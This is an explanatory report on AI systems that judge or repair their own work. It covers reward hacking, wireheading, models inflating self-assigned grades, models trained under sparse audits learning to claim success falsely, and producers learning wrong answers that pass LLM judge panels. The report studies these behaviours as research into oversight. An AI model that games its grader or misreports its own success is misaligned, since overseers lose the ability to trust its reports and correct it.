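# Systems that grade or repair their own failures

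## Who fails, who judges and who repairs

In systems that grade or repair their own failures, the party that does a piece of work also judges it, reports on it, or earns something by fixing it. For example, a garage may diagnose a fault, sell the repair and then declare the car fit to drive, or an AI model may write a program, review it and fix the bugs. Economists have studied garages, doctors and contractors in this position for decades. Similar research on AI models is much newer because, until recently, no model could write a usable review.

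Any arrangement for grading and repairing work has three roles. The producer does the work. The evaluator judges it with a score, a pass or fail, or a written review. The repairer fixes what is wrong. Another party, which economists call the principal, pays for the work or, in the case of an AI system, trains the system. The principal wants good work but mostly sees the evaluator's verdict, so this report distinguishes true quality, which is how good the work is, from the measured score, which is the number the evaluator gives it. One system may hold two or all three roles. When a system scores its own output, the arrangement is called self-grading.

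A coding agent is an AI program that reads and edits files, runs commands and writes software without a person directing each step. A company might ask one for a program that reads a customer file and sends each customer an invoice on the right day. The agent writes the program, reads it through, runs some tests, and changes the lines that failed. It has been producer, evaluator and repairer within perhaps ten minutes, and the company has seen a message that the work is done.

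### One turn of the loop

Suppose the customer file comes from Britain and gives dates with the day first. The agent fails by reading 03/04 as 4 March when it means 3 April. It then judges its own program, and either catches the misreading or approves the program as it stands. In ordinary use, the company accepts the approved program and pays for it. In training, software turns the verdict into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever earned a high number becomes more likely. If the evaluator approved the misread date, the adjusted agent is a little more likely to read dates that way in its next program.

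Wang, Hao and colleagues put the part of this loop that happens within a single task into symbols in *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of 230 systems that build something and revise it along the way. Let T be the task, Rₜ the state of the program at step t, and fₜ the feedback so far. The agent picks its next action by a rule π:

aₜ = π(T, Rₜ, fₜ)

The action changes the program, Rₜ₊₁ = U(Rₜ, aₜ), and a checker V produces new feedback from the task, the changed program and an observation o, such as the output of a test run:

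fₜ₊₁ = V(T, Rₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁)

The cycle repeats until V accepts the program or something else ends the attempt. π is the producer on the first pass and the repairer on later ones, while V is the evaluator. The program's true quality has no symbol, and it can affect the outcome only through what V observes and how V interprets it. When one model serves as both π and V, the same fault can affect both the program and its evaluation.

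### Reward, policy and moral hazard

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, code and reviews. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward. The policy, π in the formula above, is the rule that determines what the system does given what it has seen. A language model is itself the policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far.

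Most of the theory discounts later rewards by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the next reward. If γ is 0.9, delaying a reward of 10 by ten steps reduces its value to about 3.5; if γ is 0.99, the value is about 9. A system that breaks something and then fixes it takes the penalty now and gets the reward for the repair later, so it has more reason to do this when γ is higher.

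For many coding tasks, the reward can come from tests, which pass or fail. Tests can't determine whether an explanation is clear or a design is sensible, so scoring these requires judgment. This is increasingly done by an LLM judge, a large language model that scores the output of another model or its own.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. A system can do this without intending to cheat. For example, if sloppy programs with confident comments score well, reinforcement learning will produce more confident comments. Reward tampering, also called wireheading, is reward hacking that interferes with the process computing the reward, for instance by altering the file that stores the score.

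Moral hazard is a related idea from economics. It arises when one party's hidden action determines a cost that another party bears. A driver with full theft insurance has less reason to lock the car, and the insurer cannot watch the driver park. The company with the invoice program is in a similar position, because it cannot follow every choice the agent made and will have to apologise to customers. Unlike reward hacking, moral hazard does not require a score. Reward hacking can happen without any hidden action, since a system can exploit a badly chosen reward in full view. The two occur together when a contractor quietly leaves bugs in a program and then bills by the hour to fix them.

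### Three reasons for a wrong approval

The invoice program is faulty and the agent has approved it. Quite different things may have happened.

The agent may misread the date 03/04 the same way when it writes the program and when it writes the test, so the test passes even though the agent is neither lenient nor dishonest. Two separate models can also make the same error if they learned from similar material. Wang and colleagues warn that learned judges may add little independent evidence when they share the preferences or blind spots of the system whose work they check.

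Another is leniency. The agent sees that its program crashes on an empty file but lets this pass, although it would have flagged the same gap in a stranger's program. The evaluator has the knowledge it needs but applies it differently to its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect in ten models. It defines self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implicitly presents it as the model's own. The paper distinguishes this from self-preference, a judge's habit of scoring its own outputs above equally good ones by others. Self-preference can come from favoring a familiar style, whereas the paper's comparison keeps the text fixed and changes only how it is presented.

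The remaining cause is gain, which can work in two ways. In one, the agent receives a reward for every program it approves, so it falsely grades a program it should reject as acceptable. In the other, it receives a reward for every bug it fixes, so it leaves a bug in place to fix later. In this second case its grades may all be accurate, since there was a bug and the agent did fix it.

Each cause needs its own remedy because each breaks the loop at a different point. To catch shared errors, the company needs knowledge that the agent lacks. It can get this from a reviewer with different blind spots or from an external anchor, which is a check whose result the evaluated system cannot influence, such as a set of old invoices with known due dates. Telling the agent to check more carefully achieves little if it misreads the date every time. To reduce leniency, it may be enough to give the same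 model the program to review in a new conversation, with no sign that the model wrote it. The model still cannot read British dates, but it may now report the crash.

Neither measure helps when the judge gains from its verdict. An independent expert who is paid per approval still has a reason to approve. The principal has to change what it rewards, or stop a system's judgement of its own work from determining the reward for that work, which is called decoupling. Even with decoupling, an agent that gains nothing from its verdict will still approve the misread date.

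A false approval looks the same to the principal whatever caused it, and several causes may be at work at once. They can be separated only by varying one condition while holding the others fixed. If approvals fall when the same model reviews the same program without signs of authorship, leniency was part of the problem. If approvals hold steady and a different model finds the bug, a shared error is likely, though the second model may simply be a better reviewer. If approvals change with the reward scheme, gain is involved. Even this test can mislead, because a model trained with a reward for approvals may keep approving after the reward stops, and its habit then looks like leniency.

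### Early statements of the problem

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig suggest measuring the success of an agent that vacuums a dirty floor by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They withdraw the suggestion in a footnote, because under that measure "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and score well. The measure should be how clean the floor is, but that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

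On the same page, Russell and Norvig consider asking the agent how satisfied it is with its own performance. They reject the idea because some agents could not answer and others would deceive themselves, and they insist that outside observers set the standard. An outside observer addresses the worry about self-deception, but does not help as long as the principal rewards the agent for collecting dirt. The observer may weigh the dirt accurately, but the agent controls how much there is to collect.

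*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is a widely read list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which fails in different ways under two different rewards. If it earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes and be rewarded for a false reading. If it earns reward for cleaning messes up, "it may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". It might spill coffee, for example, and be rewarded for correctly reporting that it cleaned up the spill.

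Amodei and colleagues also went further than the textbook by asking where such rewards come from. One of their answers is that a robot sees only part of the office, so designers have to reward an imperfect measure of cleanliness. Another is Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In their example, the amount of bleach a robot uses normally tracks how well it cleans, but once the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it pours the bleach down the drain.

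These are all thought experiments. Neither text reports an agent that brought in dirt, and neither works out when doing so would increase the agent's total reward, which depends on how much reward it loses by making the mess, how much it gains by clearing it, and the discount factor. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) granted that such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the day, or that engineers could correct them as they went along, but predicted that they would become more common as agents grew more capable.

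### Agents that review their own code

A coding agent with all three roles is now in ordinary commercial use. In *Harness engineering* (2026), OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo describes how a small team built an internal software product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, including the tests, over roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that normally wait for a reviewer before they enter the shared code. The engineers tell Codex to review its own changes, ask other agents for further reviews, and keep revising until every agent reviewer approves. People may also review the changes, but they don't have to.

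The team also handed repair to Codex. It used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code the agents had left, until it set up background Codex tasks to look for such code and propose fixes. This is a company's account of its own product, and Lopopolo cautions that other projects should not expect the same results without similar investment. Still, it shows that one system can hold all the roles for months on software that people use daily.

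In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. An AI product reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 per cent, and in 208,145 of these the same product had written the code. The number of pull requests reviewed by the product that wrote them rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed 59 per cent of the rest. People may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

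These figures measure how common the arrangement is but give little evidence of how well it works. One product can run several models, and two products can share one, so a same-product review is not always a model judging itself. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also found that GitHub's Copilot left more comments on its own pull requests than on those of other products, 2.35 on average against 1.49. This is weak evidence against leniency, because the two groups of pull requests differed in size and kind, and a few with very many comments account for most of the gap. No one has tested whether the reviewers missed the same faults as the systems that wrote the code, because the public record doesn't identify the models or list the real defects.

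Not every such loop relies on a model's opinion. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) reviewed fifty published recipes for running coding agents unattended. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as a command that either succeeds or fails, and 22 per cent relied mainly on a model as judge. A single agent did everything in 78 per cent of the recipes. They all come from one catalogue, which favours people careful enough to publish their methods. A deterministic check is also less independent when the agent writes it, as happened with the tests in Lopopolo's project.

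Model-written judgements are now also used in training, where they change the model as well as the program. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods in which a language model supplies the preference labels or the rewards directly. It also describes a machine translation method in which the same model alternates between translating and judging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes the practice in a system with 1.6 trillion parameters. Simple rules or test cases check the answers where possible. For tasks that are hard to check, developers used to train a separate reward model on many human annotations. The DeepSeek team instead has the network under training score outputs against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging alongside its answers. The team considers the resulting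 scores highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations. These annotations are the main part of the loop that the model did not produce itself.

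## When a model's own grade is its reward

In the most direct form of self-grading, a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, modelled this as a small decision problem, proved which strategy gets the most reward, and trained two language models with this reward. No developer would build a product this way, but the set-up separates the incentive to give a high grade from the other two causes of a false approval, because a high grade increases the model's reward whether or not the model misunderstands the task or favours its own work.

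### Why the top grade always wins

At each step the model receives a prompt s and outputs an answer y together with a grade g between 0 and 1. The developer cares about the answer's true quality, R*(s, y), but the training algorithm receives only the grade, so the reward is

R̃ = g

An honest model reports a grade that matches the quality of its answer, while a wireheading model reports g = 1 whatever it has written. Africa and Ting prove that wireheading yields more reward than honest grading under three assumptions: rewards lie between 0 and 1, the top grade is available at every step, and honest grading yields an average reward of at most r < 1 because the model sometimes gets things wrong.

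A model that awards itself 1 at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No strategy can collect more, since no step can pay more than 1. Suppose the model instead works honestly for a single step and then goes back to the best strategy. It earns at most r now. From the next step onwards it earns 1/(1 − γ), which the delay shrinks to γ/(1 − γ). The honest step therefore costs at least

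1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

which is more than zero. If honest work earns 0.8 and γ is 0.9, endless top grades are worth 10, one honest step followed by top grades is worth 9.8, and permanent honesty is worth 8.

The cost term no longer includes the discount factor. An agent that makes a mess in order to clean it up has to wait for its reward, but a model that grades itself is rewarded as soon as it inflates its grade. Inflating the grade therefore increases its total reward even if later rewards count for nothing.

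The theory predicts inflated grades, but whether the answers also get worse depends on what else happens in training. The reward depends only on g, so a perfect answer and a page of nonsense earn the same reward if both are graded 1. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the best strategy, and it no longer holds if an assumption fails. For example, a model that never errs loses no reward by grading honestly, and an inspector who sometimes overrules the grade makes the top grade worth less than 1.

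### What two small models did

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, openly available models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For summaries, "accuracy" meant the ROUGE score, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

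The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model gave no grade and the reward was an external score. In the second, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The two self-grading conditions used identical prompts, so any difference between them comes from the reward and not from the act of grading.

On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grade was the reward, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With the external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average self-assigned score minus the average true score, reached about 0.92. It was already about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward.

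Reward cannot explain the 0.55 inflation, because the model earned nothing by grading itself highly. Africa and Ting read it as baseline overconfidence, which would mean the reward added only the remaining 0.37 or so. Some of the 0.55 may also come from using ROUGE to score the summaries. ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary worded differently from the reference, so a model that grades summaries by meaning will seem to inflate its grades. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are clear, inflation without an incentive was near zero or negative.

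With the incentive, inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspect that an ambiguous task makes the certain reward of a top grade more attractive early in training. A model that gets most reviews right also has little room to overstate its score.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, as expected when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. The experiment is small and uses the simplest possible manipulation. The rise in grades is not very surprising, since any working reinforcement learning algorithm should increase a number that is itself the reward. The more informative results are how overconfident the models were without the reward and how much the change in accuracy varied across models and tasks.

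In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct, and audits checked some of the reports. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim success regardless of the truth. To see why the frequency matters, suppose admitting failure earns a reward of 0, an undetected false claim earns 1, and a detected one earns −c. If audits cover a share q of the answers, a false claim earns (1 − q) − qc on average, which is more than admitting failure whenever q is below 1/(1 + c). If the penalty is as large as the reward (c = 1), audits would have to cover half of all answers to remove the incentive to make false claims.

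The IBM team ran three other games with different kinds of loopholes. Across all four games, models that had learned one exploit generally found others faster, and a model fine-tuned on a cheating model's outputs cheated more often. IBM's own account gives no rates for these effects.

### Self-rewarding language models

Developers who train a model on its own grades usually use those grades to choose which answers it should imitate. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) published an influential early version of this method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. They kept a grading example only if its scores ranked the responses as human annotators had.

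The model then trained itself in rounds. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model under training wrote four responses to each prompt and gave every response three scores out of five, which the researchers averaged. They paired the best and worst responses to each prompt, unless their scores were equal. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. The resulting model wrote and scored the next batch of responses.

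This design removes the incentive in Africa and Ting's problem. The model gets no reward for the grade itself, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the pairs unchanged. If it gave every answer full marks, there would be no pairs to train on. Training rewards the answers instead, so over the rounds the model writes more of what its grading favours, including anything it scores highly by mistake.

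Early results showed improvement on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.94 per cent after the initial fine-tuning, then rose to 15.38 and 20.44 per cent in the next two versions. In a direct comparison, the second version beat the first on 55.5 per cent of prompts and lost on 11.7 per cent. GPT-4 was the judge in both tests, so the results reflect another LLM's preferences, and true quality may have risen less.

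Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge, and they expected the gains to level off. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the designers of a successor called Meta-Rewarding argued that a judge that stops improving gives less and less useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. They also had the model grade its own grading, and they corrected for judges' bias toward long answers. Grading the grades can make them more consistent, but if the same model does both, the same errors can go uncaught at both steps.

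### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

Later schemes often do without a written verdict. In majority-vote training, the model answers the same question many times, perhaps sixteen, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each response that reaches this answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. This method can work very well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on 500 competition problems, in which the share of a mathematics model's majority answers that were correct rose from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent.

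Rewarding the majority answer can reinforce a mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of the model's samples for a question give 12 and 30 per cent give the correct answer, 15. The samples that give 12 earn the reward, so 12 becomes more common and wins the next vote more easily. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that repeated training of this kind drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

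Agreement among a model's answers therefore tends to rise faster than their correctness. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was trained on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The share of samples that matched the majority rose much faster when the majority vote determined the reward than when the true answers did. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the vote fell sharply in three other Qwen models trained on mathematics by majority vote. It stayed stable with the paper's alternative method, which uses both the original questions and rephrased versions. A mistake that depends on one wording is presumably less likely to win the vote on both.

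Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared model families and subjects. Majority voting helped only the models that had received extra training on mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement. They also tried rewarding models for confidence in their own output (self-certainty), and performance collapsed in every setting.

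### Asking the model whether it was right

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses a more flexible reward. An evaluator reads the problem and the proposed solution, then answers a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes". A probability of 1 gives a reward of 0, 0.5 gives about −0.7, and 0.01 gives about −4.6.

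In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base both produced the answers and graded them, and its grading changed along with its answers during training. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. This nearly matched a run in which the reward came from the true answers.

Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward went on rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model's solutions became formulaic and detached from the problem. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

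The collapse seems to happen even when the judge does not grow more lenient towards its own work. In shorter runs, freezing the evaluator at its original parameters made little difference, and accuracy also began to fall under two frozen evaluators from other developers. A false "Yes" still rewards the producer, so training reinforces the kind of text that draws one. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but the same late collapse followed.

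Giving the evaluator a small number of correct answers did help. For a fraction of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when they did this for 10 per cent of problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1 per cent.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The reward formula may also explain why so few were enough. Once the producer can get a near-certain "Yes" for anything, its rewards on ordinary problems are all close to 0, so the training algorithm has little difference to learn from. When the evaluator has the correct answer, it may give a wrong solution a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, for a reward of about −6.9. That is so far below the reward for a correct solution that a few problems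 with known answers can strongly influence the update.

### Errors that convince other judges too

The four-model average failed on mathematics, but an average can hide disagreement. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a stricter panel and looked more closely at what the producer had learned. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer each GSM8K training problem four times and judge its own answers without seeing the correct one, then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play.

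Zhou also kept a hidden anchor, an exact comparison with the known answer that never entered a prompt or a reward. He made the model answer in a rigid format without step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to study. On all 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run, he replaced the judge's verdict with the exact comparison and changed nothing else. The inflation disappeared, so it came from the judge's reward and not from DPO.

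Zhou tested the original, untrained judge on a smaller set of 128 problems. It accepted 65 per cent of the model's wrong answers from before self-play and 89 per cent of those from after, so the wrong answers themselves had changed. The newly accepted errors were cleanly structured but had bad arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than the earlier ones, so padding does not explain why the judge accepted them.

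If the model had learned only the quirks of its own judging, an outside judge should have caught the errors, so Zhou had other models score the same answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of his three runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
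| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel's 55 per cent comes from the mildest of the three runs, and the average was 65 per cent. A unanimous panel is a strong safeguard only if its members make different mistakes. Zhou found that all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their errors were independent. When he used the unanimous panel as the training reward, the share of the model's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. Qwen3-14B, which played no part in the reward, also accepted wrong answers more often.

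Shared error and gain work together here. The judges all accept certain kinds of plausible wrong answers, which alone would inflate their scores by a roughly constant amount. But the producer earns a reward for each acceptance, so training shifts its answers towards those kinds.

With Gemma-3-12B as both producer and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs; in the other two, the pass rate did not rise significantly. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter judge that initially accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers. It can also arise without training. Zhou had a small Qwen model write sixteen programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one the model rated highest. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.59 with this selection, while the share of programs that passed the hidden tests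 rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

### How large the gap can get

Zhou also derived a limit on the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth. Let a be the producer's accuracy, T the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong answers it accepts. The pass rate is

p = aT + (1 − a)F

Subtracting a gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T) ≤ 1 − a

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, and then it equals the producer's error rate. Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, though at any given moment it follows from the fact that a pass rate cannot exceed 1. The experiments show how close training comes to that bound. With reasoning switched off, the starting accuracy of 0.209 allowed a gap of up to 0.791, and self-play produced one of 0.735. With reasoning switched on, the starting accuracy was 0.836, so the limit was 0.164, and the observed gap was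 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and the judge ended up slightly too strict.

The grade inflation in Africa and Ting's experiment has the same limit, because a grade can't go above 1. The danger therefore depends on how often a model fails at the particular task. Training a strong model on its own grades may be safe when the problems are easy but very risky when they are at the edge of its ability, where developers are most likely to lack true answers.

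### A judge that has to answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if it was uncertain, but it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted an acceptance only if the two answers matched exactly. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2 per cent, even though the judge could see the proposed answer the whole time.

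Zhou's explanation is that seeing a finished answer influences how the judge works through the problem. In a still stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer, and a program then compares the two answers. This method accepts a wrong answer only if the judge makes the same mistake, so the rate of false acceptance cannot exceed the judge's own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems this way, so its false acceptance rate could be at most about 7 per cent. The observed rate was about 1 per cent.

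This blind solution stayed accurate when used as the training reward, accepting none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward stopped the false improvement, but the producer's accuracy in mathematics stayed essentially flat.

These conditions favoured the remedy. The model solved about a fifth of the problems as the producer, with its reasoning switched off, but nearly all of them as the judge. Outside an experiment, producer and judge will often have about the same ability, and a judge that fails half the time has a much looser limit. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, or word fragments, while the blind solver could write 2,048 with reasoning switched on, so some of the improvement there may come from the extra tokens.

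The effect of answering first depends on the judge's ability. In the coding experiment, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which excludes most essays and designs. It doesn't prevent errors the judge would make anyway, such as the misread date in the invoice program.

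### Where self-training helps

Majority voting and meta-evaluation both raised accuracy a great deal before they failed, though neither used true answers as a reward. This is puzzling if each question is considered separately, because a vote only reflects the answer the model already tends to give. Wilson and colleagues argue for considering the whole training step. Each step in their experiments used 256 questions to make a single adjustment to parameters that all questions share. In typical batches, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label had little effect even on its own question.

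The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they push the parameters in a common direction. If their pushes are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Correct labels push in a shared direction, so once there are enough of them, the sum of their pushes grows in proportion to their number. With unrelated errors, going from 100 questions to 400 roughly doubles the combined error but nearly quadruples the useful signal.

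Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the true one. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random left the estimated cosine at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Flipping 31 per cent this way gave a cosine of −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly away from the true direction. Majority voting mislabelled 7.5 per cent of responses but still had a cosine of 0.997, because its errors were specific to individual questions.

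This account also fits the failures. A judge that accepts confident assurances or tidy but wrong arithmetic repeats the same kind of error across questions, as the rule about length does. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when training returns to the same few problems until errors on them accumulate. The rapid rise in agreement involved only thirty problems, from the 2024 examination.

They followed one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for only 20 training steps, and the errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than chance would predict. On 500 held-out problems, the majority answer was correct 74.7 per cent of the time before training, 77.2 per cent after training on votes, and 84.5 per cent after a parallel run that trained on true answers. Training on votes improved single answers far more than majority answers, raising their accuracy by about 24 percentage points.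 The model had mostly learned to give on its first attempt the answer it would otherwise have given most often in 64 attempts. Yuan and colleagues concluded something similar about self-rewarding models.

Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest held-out problems. After training, it was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others.

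A model needs sound reasoning before it can benefit from grading itself. Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama models that failed under weak rewards often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. After the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on worked reasoning, majority-vote training began to help, and it helped more when the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. The worked reasoning came from outside the self-grading loop, and the researchers had kept only examples with correct final answers.

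Self-judgement can also help when correct answers are available but don't capture everything the developer wants. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on reading-comprehension questions with a reward for matching the correct answer, then also based the reward on the model's own verdict on whether the text supported the answer. Accuracy rose from 61.8 to 70.4 per cent on a separate test where the model should follow a text that contradicts common knowledge, but average accuracy fell from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent on held-out questions of the kind used in training.

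## Why models judge their own work leniently

A model can favour its own work even when it gains nothing by doing so. Most research on this habit concerns self-preference. In the usual test, a model reads a question and two unlabelled answers, one of which it wrote in a separate conversation, and picks the one it judges better, with no reward depending on its choice. But a model that picks its own wrong answer may be lenient, or it may be repeating the mistake that produced the answer.

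The order in which a model sees two answers also affects which one it prefers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that when two news summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 per cent and Llama 2 89 per cent. Researchers therefore run each comparison in both orders, then average the results or discard the contradictory ones.

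Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the bias by comparing judges with people. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, and defined

bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. A judge that disagrees with people equally often in both situations scores 0, even if it disagrees with them often. Three of the other models had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own responses.

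People had preferred GPT-4's response in about seven out of eight of these pairs. The pairs it lost may have been unusually close, and any judge would agree with people less often on close pairs, so 0.52 may overstate GPT-4's bias toward its own responses.

### Recognition and familiarity

The answers are unlabelled, so a judge that favours its own must be responding to something in the text. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models recognise their own writing. They use "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can tell its own texts from those of others, without implying that it is self-aware. GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy when the alternatives came from people and two other models. Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90 per cent. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition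 across the fine-tuned versions.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labeled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On one of two collections of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled as its own, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2.

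Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, that models rate text more highly when they assign it a higher probability. They measured this probability with perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, and 2 if it gives every word one in two. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model mostly picks words it gives a high probability.

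Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most also favoured other models' responses about as often as their own, which suggests that they favour familiar text regardless of which model wrote it. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

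Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge's choices between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which means a linear relationship with perplexity accounts for about 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers at the same difference in perplexity. This evidence is indirect because the experiment tested preference for a language, not for the judge's own text.

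*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested the role of self-recognition by disguising who wrote an answer. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged pairs of answers in which only one was correct. When two words in a judge's own explanation were replaced with synonyms, the judge recognized its work less often and more often accepted another model's correct answer over its own wrong one. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a drop in the explanation's quality is unlikely to be the main reason for the change.

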